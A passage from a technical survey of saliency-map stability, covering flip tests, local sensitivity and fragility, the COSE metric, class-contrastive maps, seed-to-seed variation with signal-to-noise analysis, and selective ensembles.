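| Follows the object | (0, 1, 2, 5) | (5, 2, 1, 0) | −0.86 | 1 |
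| Stays on the left of the frame | (5, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 5) | 1 | −0.86 |

Anyone who forgets to flip the map back will give a perfect score to a map that ignores where the object is.

If the network is exactly invariant to flips, its gradient passes the test automatically. Write the flip as a matrix $P$ that rearranges the pixels, so that $P^{-1} = P^\top$. Differentiating both sides of $f_c(Px) = f_c(x)$ gives $P^\top \nabla f_c(Px) = \nabla f_c(x)$, and therefore

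$$\nabla f_c(Px) = P\,\nabla f_c(x)$$

Integrated Gradients also passes if flipping leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does when the baseline is a black image. Gradient SHAP, a related method that uses random baselines, is not guaranteed to pass. Crabbé and van der Schaar show an example in which an invariant network gave an image of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the two Gradient SHAP maps clearly differed.

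A network that is almost invariant to a transformation may not have an almost equivariant gradient. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000\,x_1)$ to a class score changes the score by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative by up to 1. Similarly, during the training of two networks whose design favours invariance to rotations and reflections without enforcing it, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. Most image classifiers are only approximately invariant to flips, so a failed flip test doesn't show an error in computing the gradient. The network may actually respond to different pixels in the mirror image.

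In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a flip test on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches in every layer. They searched for the image regions that best support the prediction, adding one region at a time, instead of using gradients. Their stability score is an IoU with a penalty for very large regions. The smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, scored only 0.14 on 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained the network further, rewarding it when the search on a flipped image selected the mirrored regions in the same order. This raised the score to 0.27 and lowered accuracy from 93.6 to 93.3 percent.

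Two older training methods that align gradient-based maps left the stability score at 0.14 and 0.13. Jiao and colleagues argue that making two maps agree doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the same evidence in both images, because the maps may not be faithful. Their method probably had an advantage in this comparison, since they illustrate the stability test with maps from the same kind of search they used in training.

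### Local sensitivity and fragile maps

Local sensitivity is the largest change in the map per unit change in the image, among all images $x'$ within a small distance $r$ of $x$:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert S(x') - S(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

For the two-pixel network with a kink at $x_2 = 0.5$, the plain gradient changes by 4 between the images (0.6, 0.499) and (0.6, 0.501). The images are 0.002 apart, so the ratio of the two is 2,000. For images ten times closer together on either side of the kink, the ratio is 20,000, and it has no upper limit. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) avoids this problem by not dividing by the distance between the images. Its measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map within distance $r$ of the image, which in this example is 4 however close the images are to the kink.

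SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ and very many copies has a local sensitivity of at most about 16 in the same example. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's local sensitivity always has an upper limit if the network's gradients are bounded. The limit rises with the largest gradient, falls as the added noise increases, and doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

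Sarpong and Commey describe a result that, under certain conditions, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity without increasing the map's error in predicting changes in the output. They see the real conflict as between describing the network at a single image and describing its average behaviour around that image.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. On average, less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image. For comparison, two unrelated selections of 1,000 pixels from about 50,000 would share only 2 percent. The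 random noise also left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Changes designed to alter the map altered it far more. In one case they moved the saliency from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local sensitivity ratio for saliency maps. They altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the class probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient maps looked very different. They searched for the largest ratio, so the values they found are only lower bounds on the true maximum. They used the ratios only to compare methods, because no value is ideal for every purpose.

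As in the two-pixel example, a fragile map isn't necessarily wrong, and Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would accept unstable details in a map meant for debugging, but they think a map meant to explain the data should be at least as stable as the network, and perhaps more stable.

### COSE: stable when the answer stays, different when it changes

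Stability alone is easy to achieve with a map that never changes. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, therefore combine two scores, consistency and sensitivity. To calculate consistency, they transform an image, keep the cases where the predicted class stays the same, and average the SSIM between the maps before and after. They first undo flips, shifts and rotations on the map. To calculate sensitivity, they keep the cases where the predicted class changes and average one minus the SSIM. High sensitivity is good here, unlike high local sensitivity. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

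$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

With a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but COSE is 0.18. A map that never changes has a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is also 0.

Sensitivity also includes cases where the image stays the same and the network changes. Daroya and colleagues saved copies of each network during training and compared each copy's maps with the finished network's whenever the two predicted different classes. In the image-by-network table, each saved copy would be another column, so COSE measures variation across networks as well as images.

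Daroya and colleagues used five datasets: CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), CUB200 (200 bird species), EuroSAT (satellite images) and a set of 102 kinds of flowers. They tested four architectures: the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and the transformers Swin-T and ViT-B/16. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs with labels, and others on the same photographs without labels. The 13 transformations included flips, shifts of up to 32 pixels, rotations of up to 135 degrees, blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour, all of which were also used in training. They tested 3,060 or 30,600 samples for each pairing of network and dataset, depending on the speed of the saliency method.

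The table gives their overall COSE scores in percent, with SSIM and with Spearman correlation as the similarity measure. The column for each architecture averages the SSIM scores on the five datasets with equal weight. Blur IG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients that replace the straight line from the baseline with other paths.

| Method | Overall, SSIM | Overall, Spearman | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
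|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7 | 77.8 | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Blur IG | 63.2 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.3 | 59.6 | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 60.1 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided IG | 54.7 | 56.0 | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.6 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

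Grad-CAM ranks first with both measures. It leads second-placed Blur IG by 1.4 points with SSIM and second-placed LIME by 11 points with Spearman.

A method whose maps have no connection with the prediction can score a COSE of 50 percent, only about 15 points below Grad-CAM's overall score. If two maps have an average SSIM of $s$ whether or not the predicted class changes, then consistency is $s$, sensitivity is $1 - s$, and COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at 50 percent when $s = 0.5$. A score above 50 percent shows that the maps changed more, on average, when the class changed. But strong transformations change both the map and the class more often than weak ones, so some of this difference would appear even if the map did not depend on the class.

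Daroya and colleagues found that as blur, brightness and the other photometric changes became stronger, consistency fell, sensitivity rose and COSE stayed about the same. The strength of geometric changes made little difference, and they say that most methods have more trouble with photometric changes.

They also checked whether maps of the original and transformed images were more similar where the network was more accurate, which would be desirable. The correlation between accuracy and SSIM was 0.33 for LIME, 0.22 for Grad-CAM, close to zero for Integrated Gradients and Blur IG, and about −0.3 for SmoothGrad and Guided IG.

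For every method, the two transformers as a group score higher than the two convolutional architectures, by 2 to 7 points. Daroya and colleagues suggest that this is because a transformer combines information from the whole image, while a convolutional layer uses only a small area. They found little difference between networks pre-trained with and without labels, or between larger and smaller versions of an architecture. With Grad-CAM++, however, ConvNeXt scores higher than both transformers, and the convolutional group falls behind only because ResNet50 scores very low. The convolutional group also includes the least accurate network, a ConvNeXt pre-trained without labels that classified only 48 percent of the flowers correctly.

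Grad-CAM's main weakness is on CUB200, the bird dataset. With ResNet50, its COSE there is 44 percent, compared with about 62 percent on each of the other four datasets. Integrated Gradients reaches 60 percent on CUB200 with the same network. Daroya and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to its tendency to mark large areas. Two bird species may differ only in a small patch of feathers, so the network's prediction can change from one species to another while Grad-CAM still marks the bird's chest. *Finer-CAM* (2025) addresses this by comparing the target class with similar classes and highlighting the details that distinguish them. On the other three architectures, Grad-CAM scores 61 to 65 percent on CUB200, so the problem depends heavily on the network.

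### Asking the same image about another class

When an image is changed until the prediction changes, it is hard to tell whether the new class or the new pixels caused the map to change. Computing maps for two classes with the same image and network avoids this problem. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) did this for the most and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With Guided Backpropagation, the rank correlation between the two maps was close to 1, so the map for a corgi was almost the same as the map for a spider, even though the picture contained no spider. Grad-CAM's correlations were negative. The paper considers zero ideal, but a negative value may mean that evidence for one class counts against the other.

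Grad-CAM became less useful at earlier layers, where filters are less specific to a class. Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight, so if a filter responds to both dogs and cats, that weight can't make the map highlight one animal more than the other.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for the two most likely classes, a harder pair than the most and least likely. For each correctly classified photograph, they took the top 5 percent of pixels in each map and calculated the share in common. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences from a fixed value, to check whether the median share was below 50 percent. They tested six methods based on Grad-CAM's idea of weighting feature maps, starting from 1,000 randomly chosen photographs for each network and dataset. The table shows where the share was significantly below 50 percent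 on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score-CAM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LayerCAM | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | No | Yes | No |

CASE is their own method. It starts from the gradient $\gamma$ of the class score with respect to the feature maps and computes the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the part of $\gamma$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

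$$\gamma_\perp = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

CASE's low overlap results partly from this construction, which is designed to remove what similar classes share. To test whether the remaining pixels still affected the prediction, Williamson and colleagues deleted the top 5 percent and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50, the fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which were not significantly different. On VGG-19, it was 0.132 for CASE, significantly less than the 0.154 for LayerCAM, so the pixels that distinguish a class from similar ones aren't always those that contribute most to its score.

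The 50 percent threshold is lenient, because unrelated selections would share only 5 percent. With hundreds of photographs, even a median slightly below 50 percent can give a tiny p-value, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the maps differ much. A "no" isn't always a fault, since two breeds of terrier may share most of their evidence. Blank maps can also pass, because the top 5 percent of a blank map is arbitrary and may overlap little with the other map's. Williamson and colleagues describe Score-CAM's maps as often identical or absent in their ResNet examples, yet Score-CAM passes on ResNet-50.

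All six methods passed on DenseNet-201. To check that this wasn't an accident of training, Williamson and colleagues trained the architecture on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds. Every method passed with every seed, and the methods ranked in roughly the same order. This shows that each network's maps differ between classes, but Williamson and colleagues didn't test whether the five networks produce the same map for the same class.

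The choice of layer mattered far more than the seed. When Williamson and colleagues moved from DenseNet-201's last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed on ImageNet. The other four methods had p-values of 1, which means most overlaps were well above 50 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the small number of active channels in the convolutional layer, fewer than 20 for an average class. But that layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so its maps leave out most of what the classifier uses. The class differences in the convolutional layer may therefore have little bearing on the prediction as a whole.

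### When too little variation is a defect

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that a constant saliency map has the best possible max-sensitivity, and warns that lowering a map's sensitivity can push it towards such an uninformative explanation. Real maps can also be partly constant. *DAVE* (2026) finds that parts of a vision transformer's gradient map are largely the same for every image, and that these parts can dominate the map without explaining the prediction. It filters them out by keeping only the parts that move with the image under small shifts and similar transformations.

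The size of this common part can be estimated from one network's maps of many unrelated images. As with maps of one image from several networks, the mean Pearson correlation between pairs approximates the share of the variation that all the maps have in common. A mean correlation of 0.6 would mean that about 60 percent of the average map's variation could be predicted without seeing the image. Some of this shared variation may be legitimate, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Comparing photographs with the subject in different places would help to separate this effect from patterns that the saliency method itself introduces.

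A small spread in a cohesion score is a weaker warning, because maps that mark entirely different objects can have the same bounding-box area.

High consistency can also come from maps that barely respond to anything. In Daroya and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM++ had a consistency of 0.92 for a rotated bird, but a sensitivity of only 0.10 when they compared a finished network with a copy saved 30 percent of the way through training. A developer trying to find out why a network's prediction had changed would see almost the same heatmap before and after.

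## Variation across networks trained with different random seeds

Each row of the image-by-network table keeps the photograph fixed and changes the network. The simplest way to get another network is to train the same architecture on the same data with a new random seed. Woerl and colleagues did this 30 times for each of three architectures, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks classified between 87.4 and 89.1 percent of the Imagenette validation images correctly, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one over another. The networks' gradient maps of the same photograph often looked very different. For a picture of a golf ball, the highlighted areas had almost no overlap.

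The researchers picked such examples by hand because they varied so much. To find out how typical they are, we need a number that measures the variation across the whole row.

### The average map and the noise around it

Take one image $x$ and imagine training the network with every possible seed. Each pixel $i$ then has an average score $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$:

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_w\big[S_i(x,w)\big], \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_w\big[(S_i(x,w)-\mu_i)^2\big]$$

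The average scores form the mean map. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares its size with the size of the variation around it, summed over all pixels:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, and half the networks produce the map (1, 0) while the other half produce (0, 1). The mean map is then (0.5, 0.5), each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the SNR is 1.

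The SNR also predicts how similar the maps of two networks will be. Write network $j$'s map as the mean map plus its own noise, $S_j = \mu + \varepsilon_j$. If the seeds are independent, the noise of two networks is independent too, so it averages out when the maps are multiplied pixel by pixel. It doesn't average out when a map is multiplied by itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_j \cdot S_k] = \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert S_j\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$$

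Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the expected cosine similarity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(S_j,S_k)] \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2}$$

The formula correctly gives 0.5 in the two-pixel example, where half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0. It works well when all the maps have about the same length. If half the networks produced the same map as the others but twice as bright, the SNR would be 3 and the formula would give 0.9, although the true cosine is 1.

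### Eight methods compared

The table shows the average SNR on Imagenette. The last column gives the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps, calculated from the ResNet18 SNR. These values are approximate because the SNR was already averaged over images.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Expected cosine, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
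| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

For ResNet18's input gradient, the noise is 70 percent larger than the signal. Only Grad-CAM has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) above 1. When Woerl and colleagues used SSIM instead of SNR, the methods ranked similarly, although LIME did somewhat worse. They checked this on only four images.

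Even these low SNRs are slight overestimates, because an average of 30 maps still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Thirty maps of pure noise centred on zero would have an SNR of about 0.18 rather than 0. Removing this noise contribution lowers the ResNet18 SNR from 0.589 to about 0.56 for the input gradient and from 0.386 to about 0.34 for SHAP.

Grad-CAM's lead is harder to interpret, because some of it probably comes from the format of the maps. If the maps go through the usual final ReLU, they have no negative scores, so the scores can't cancel. Pure noise put through a ReLU has an SNR of 0.68, and noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an SNR of 1.73, which is higher than that of VGG19's top-layer maps. A standard ResNet18 also shrinks a 128 by 128 photograph to a 4 by 4 grid at its last convolutional layer, so each score summarises a large area. A fairer comparison would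 first average the gradient maps over the same 16 squares. Woerl and colleagues still found pairs of top-layer maps that differed enough to suggest different interpretations of the same photograph of a dog.

SmoothGrad makes a saliency map look cleaner, but it did little to improve agreement between networks when Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of Integrated Gradients. The SNR for ResNet18 went from 0.695 to 0.681 (on a smaller sample of images). SmoothGrad averages out jumps between one network's maps for neighbouring images, but if two networks respond to different parts of the same object, their smoothed maps will still differ.

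Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP does worst because a method that picks out exactly the features one network uses may show the effect of the seed more clearly. SHAP's own random sampling may also contribute, since the SNR would count it as training noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effects of retraining and sampling on tabular data by changing one seed at a time. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's seed on the small German Credit and Diabetes datasets, while SHAP's seed caused more on two larger datasets. The 0.386 therefore can't be taken as a pure measure of how much the networks differ.

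### Images, classes and architectures

There are large differences between pictures that the averages don't show. The SNR of the input gradient varied between the ten Imagenette classes, and VGG19 and ResNet101 showed a similar pattern across classes, with lower SNRs. Something about the pictures must make some maps more stable than others, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the SNR and the quality of the prediction. A user therefore can't pick out the stable maps by looking for confident predictions.

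To study the effect of architecture, they trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, with and without ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. They trained 20 networks for each combination.

The SNR increased roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters. Woerl and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because a wide network adds up many paths from the pixels to the score and the noise partly cancels.

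Adding layers lowered the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), but in the larger networks the effect depended on the saliency method. From ResNet18 to ResNet101, the SNR of the input gradient fell from 0.589 to 0.444, while that of top-layer Grad-CAM rose from 2.363 to 3.171.

Nonlinearity had the largest effect on the SNR. Adding either ReLUs or max-pooling reduced it sharply, and the simplest linear networks had by far the highest values. Training such a network is a convex problem, so every run approaches the same minimum error, as with the support vector machine in Watson and colleagues' experiments. A linear network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is also the same for every image, and its maps, though the most reproducible, contain no information about the particular image.

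Some training choices had less effect on the SNR. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, another way of rescaling a layer's values, raised the SNR only from 0.694 to 0.702. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of a faster schedule gave an SNR of 0.79, so the fast schedule wasn't the source of the noise.

### Starting weights and everything else

A new seed changes both a network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. To separate these effects, Woerl and colleagues trained a set of ResNet18 networks that began with the same weights and differed only in the random choices. The average SNR was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights also varied.

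These figures are easier to interpret as expected cosines, which measure the share of a map's squared length that two networks have in common. The expected cosine is 0.33 for networks with different starting weights and 0.41 for networks with the same ones. So about 33 percent of a typical map's squared length is common to all the networks, another 8 percent is common to networks with the same starting weights, and the remaining 59 percent is specific to a single training run. These percentages are rough, because the same architecture had an SNR of 0.589 in the main table and 0.694 here, and that unexplained gap is almost as large as the effect of the starting weights.

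Starting weights could matter more than their 8 percent share. The effect of a given data order may depend on the starting weights, and the 59 percent includes this joint effect. Changing the starting weights alone could then alter the map almost as much as changing everything.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained four sets of 100 networks. They varied only the starting weights in the first set, only the data order in the second, only the dropout pattern in the third, and all three in the fourth. For images, they used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the share of top-scoring features that two networks had in common, using four saliency methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

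On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, about as low as varying everything. On images, the overlap differed much less between the three sources of randomness. This fits the idea that any one random change can send an image network towards a different solution. However, Apicella and colleagues note that they used different architectures for the two kinds of data, so they can't say whether the data or the architecture caused the contrast.

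One of their suggested reasons doesn't hold. They write that chance overlap is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10 percent covers about 307 values there and only a handful in a table. But two unrelated selections of 10 percent share 10 percent of their values on average, however many values there are. Having fewer values only makes the overlap vary more around that average.

### What averaging does, and what the average describes

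If someone averages the maps of $n$ networks, the mean map stays the same and the noise variance at each pixel falls to $\sigma_i^2/n$. The SNR of the average is therefore

$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\;\text{SNR}$$

Averaging maps over 30 networks multiplies the SNR by about 5.5, and averaging over 50 multiplies it by about 7. For ResNet18's input gradient, 30 networks raise the SNR from 0.589 to 3.2. Two research groups that each trained 30 networks could expect a cosine of 0.91 between their averaged maps, compared with 0.26 between single maps.

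An SNR of 3 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9. By the same formula, reaching that level takes 26 networks for the input gradient, 61 for SHAP and two for top-layer Grad-CAM. Woerl and colleagues admit that plain averaging is inefficient. For people who can't average over enough networks, they recommend top-layer Grad-CAM as the least affected method, but warn that the remaining variation may still matter in critical applications.

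For plain gradients, it is possible to say exactly what the average describes. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f_j(x) = \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\Big)$$

Averaging the gradient maps of networks trained with different seeds gives the gradient map of their ensemble, the classifier that averages their scores. The same is true of Integrated Gradients if every network uses the same baseline. It isn't true of Grad-CAM, which applies a ReLU after summing over filters, or of maps of absolute gradients.

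An averaged map can thus explain the ensemble accurately but explain every individual network poorly. In the two-pixel example, half the networks rely on one pixel and half on the other. An average over 100 networks has an SNR of 10 and marks both pixels equally, yet no network uses both. If half the networks gave a pixel a score of 1 and half gave it −1, the average would be 0, the same as for a pixel that no network uses.

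After looking through many saliency maps of the same images, Woerl and colleagues concluded that networks trained with different random seeds partly focus on different features of the class, and that the maps also contain background noise. They also generated images that maximise a class score. Images generated with the combined score of 20 networks often showed more complete features of the class than those generated with a single network.

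That completeness is useful to a biologist who wants to know which features in the data predict an outcome. But the average is still specific to one architecture, one dataset and one set of training settings, as Woerl and colleagues stress. It is of little use to a loan applicant unless the bank uses the ensemble to make its decision.

Apicella and colleagues advise publishing an averaged map with its standard deviation across networks, or with how often each feature appears among the top $k$. Either would reveal the problem in the two-pixel example, because the standard deviation at each pixel is as large as the average and each pixel ranks first in only half the networks.

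### Identical labels and different gradients

Networks trained with different random seeds can have similar accuracy but different saliency explanations. Black and colleagues proved that classifiers can assign identical labels and still have unrelated gradients. A single pixel whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1 is enough to illustrate their construction.

If the original classifier has the score $x - 0.5$, its label is positive above 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The unrelated function $g(x) = -x$ has a gradient of −1. Shifting $g$ above zero where the label should be positive gives $1.1 - x$, and shifting it below zero where the label should be negative gives $-0.1 - x$. These two pieces don't meet at 0.5, so within a thin strip, say from 0.49 to 0.51, each is multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero at 0.5. The new classifier assigns the same labels as the original, but its gradient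 is −1 everywhere outside the strip.

At a bright pixel, a gradient map would show that more brightness moves the score toward the positive class in the original classifier and away from it in the new one, and both maps would be correct. Inside the strip, the new classifier's score rises from −0.59 to 0.59, but a gradient taken outside the strip doesn't show this rise.

For $x = 0.9$ and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the whole path, including the strip, and gives the pixel a score of 0.9 in the original classifier and 0.3 in the new one. The scores differ in size but have the same sign, so the theorem is a stronger warning about plain gradients than about Integrated Gradients, at least when the baseline and the image have different labels.

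To see how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained 200 networks with different seeds on each of two image datasets and 500 on each of five tabular ones. They compared gradient maps of the same input across different networks and of different inputs within the same network.

| Dataset | Measure | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|
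| Fashion-MNIST | SSIM | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pearson | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colon tissue | SSIM | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Colon tissue | Pearson | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| German Credit | Pearson | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| German Credit | Top five in common | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Taiwanese Credit | Pearson | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Taiwanese Credit | Top five in common | 0.55 | 0.76 |

On Fashion-MNIST, one network's saliency maps for two different garments were more similar in SSIM than two networks' maps for the same garment. By this measure, the maps depended more on the network than on the image. By Pearson correlation, the network and the image mattered equally. The dataset makes the SSIM result more likely, because every garment is centred on a black background and a network's maps can therefore share much of their shape.

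These baselines are not chance levels, because two maps from one network share that network's peculiarities and can easily be more alike than unrelated maps. Calculating a chance level requires comparing maps of different pictures from different networks, as *AtomEx* did.

On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, two networks had on average just over one of their five most important features in common for the same applicant, compared with exactly one for two different applicants in the same network. Some of this disagreement may come from the predictions, because at least two networks gave different labels to 57 percent of the test applicants. Differing predictions can't explain much of the result on Fashion-MNIST, where the figure was at most about 11 percent.

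The networks for the colon images agreed far better, and only they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Sharing most of their starting weights probably helps, although their images and architectures also differ from those of the other networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson went further and froze the pretrained layers, so only the final layers, the data split and a later pruning step could make their networks differ. How well that study's high agreement scores support the claim that explanations survive retraining depends on how much of the network was retrained.

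Their results also show that networks' predictions can be more or less strongly correlated than their saliency maps. Ten DenseNet161 networks had a mean correlation of 0.90 between their predictions and 0.78 between their Grad-CAM maps. For VGG16, the correlations were 0.81 for predictions and 0.99 for maps.

### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues propose an ensemble that can abstain from predicting. Each of its $n$ networks votes for a class. A statistical test then computes how likely the votes for the top two classes would be to split at least this unevenly if both classes were equally likely to receive a vote. If that probability is 5 percent or less, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. Otherwise, it abstains.

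Five networks are too few to give an answer, because even a vote of 5 to 0 has a probability of 6.25 percent under this test. All the ensembles of five therefore abstained on every input. Ten networks can answer with a vote of 9 to 1 but not 8 to 2.

The rule guarantees that, for any input, the ensemble has at most a 5 percent probability of returning a label other than the one the training procedure would produce most often over all seeds. If the ensemble abstains on a share $\beta$ of inputs on average, two ensembles give different outputs on at most a share $2(0.05 + \beta)$ of inputs, counting an abstention as an output.

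In the experiments, no two selective ensembles of ten or more networks contradicted each other on a test input when both gave an answer. With 20 networks, they abstained on 3.6 percent of the Fashion-MNIST images, 1.9 percent of the colon images and 16.5 percent of the German Credit applicants. Ordinary ensembles of 20, which always answer, gave conflicting labels for 2.6, 1.0 and 15.5 percent, respectively.

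The guarantee covers only labels, not explanations. To explain the ensemble's predictions, Black and colleagues averaged its members' gradient maps for the majority class, and found that ensembling roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. Abstaining contributed noticeably only where it happened often, as on German Credit, by removing the least stable applicants from the comparison, and the rest of the gain came from averaging.

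The size of that gain follows from the SNR formula. If two single maps have a similarity of $r$, measured as a cosine or a Pearson correlation, two averages of $n$ maps have an expected similarity of about

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With 15 networks, the formula predicts 0.85 for German Credit, where $r = 0.28$, and 0.96 for Fashion-MNIST. It implies that the growth with $n$ flattens, and most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so networks, although Black and colleagues describe the growth as linear.

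Users also have to accept that some inputs get no explanation. On German Credit, about one applicant in six would receive neither a decision nor an explanation.

### Comparing only networks that agree

Two networks can produce different maps because one performs worse or because they predict different classes. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) removed both causes before comparing maps. They studied text classifiers, where the map gives a score to each word or part of a word.

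For each dataset, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model 200 times, each with a different seed. The seed set the order of the data, the dropout pattern and the starting weights of the final classification layers. They kept only the networks whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only the texts to which all these networks gave the same label. They computed the saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. LRP has no random component, so any remaining disagreement between the maps comes from training.

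One measure of agreement between networks correlates each network's saliency map with the average map of the others. This gives higher values than correlating pairs of maps, because averaging many maps removes most of the noise. With 100 networks, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a mean pairwise correlation of only about 0.5.

Loncour and colleagues built an artificial task with only one right explanation. They generated 10,000 ten-word sentences, half containing "John" and half containing "James" in the same position, and the name determined the label. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy and their saliency maps were almost identical, with a high score only for the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training slightly lowered the agreement between maps, even though the name still determined the label.

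They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence of "John" distinguished the classes. For texts without "John", the score dropped to around 0.7. The evidence for this class is a missing word, but a map can assign scores only to words that are present. The maps from different networks distributed scores differently over the remaining words, but they partly agreed, with higher average scores near the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. None of those words matters for the task, so this partial agreement does not reveal the real reason for the label. An image class defined by something absent, such as a scan with no tumour, could cause the same difficulty.

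Agreement also differed significantly between two real tasks: telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and telling news from opinion in French press articles. Loncour and colleagues think this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differ in length and language.

Saliency maps still differ when the networks' accuracy and labels match. But texts that a hundred networks label alike are probably easier than average, so the maps may agree more on these texts than they would on the hard cases a user might see.

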